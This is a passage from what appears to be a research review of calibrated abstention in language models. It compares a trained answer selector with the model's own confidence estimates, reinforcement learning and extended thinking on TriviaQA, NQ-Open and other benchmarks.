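| Original model's estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
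| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | n/a | 0 | 0% | n/a | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions and made fewer errors on those it answered. Nearly all the extra answers came at the stricter threshold, where the original model's estimate allowed only 2 answers out of 2,000. Training the selector took 1.9 hours for three runs, compared with 23.7 hours for twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

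The gains from reinforcement learning varied too much between runs to be conclusive. One difficulty is that if all eight replies to a question give an answer, raising the threshold lowers every reward by the same amount, so the change cancels out when the replies are compared. The model can learn the penalty for answering only when some of its replies abstain.

The selector did not transfer well to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original estimate did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648). But 43% of the answers it let through were wrong, which is too many for either threshold, and always abstaining would have scored higher. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the probabilities only on TriviaQA. Since the ranking was fairly good, an obvious next step would be to adjust the probabilities again on a few hundred questions from NQ-Open.

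Strict grading made the results look somewhat worse than they were. In a review of 150 replies, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting these labels hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, and its score on NQ-Open was still slightly below zero.

A selector like this can withhold doubtful sets from users, but it can't correct them. It would suit a content-moderation system that sends uncertain cases to a person, but would help little in one that has to label every post.

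### Comparing these gains with thinking

The fairest comparison is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the competition on news events, because the questions and scoring were the same throughout. Turning on thinking raised its score by 3.8 points, and a majority vote among three replies without thinking raised it by 1.6. That difference is about nine questions out of 400, too small to show which is the better use of computation. The consistency rules added 5.6 points to the version with thinking, clearly more than voting added, but largely because the dataset repeated its options.

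Choice Funnel's gain of 26 points for Phi-3 is not comparable with the 0.1 points that thinking added for Claude 3.7 on SATA-Bench. Phi-3 started at 3% because the software read only the first token of its reply, whereas Claude without thinking could already reason step by step in writing. To compare the two methods, researchers would need to test one open model under three conditions (a written answer, thinking and Choice Funnel) and measure the computation each used.

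*CALIBER* compares confidence more cleanly, because every method started from the same model and trained for the same number of steps. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised the 30B model's accuracy in mathematics from 75.1% to 83.3%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.137 to 0.162 in mathematics and from 0.248 to 0.400 on the science questions. Including confidence in the reward prevented the model from getting worse at judging its answers. These results show the effect of training, not of letting a finished model think for longer. Terven and colleagues kept thinking off throughout, so their study can't show whether a selector would still help a model with thinking turned on.
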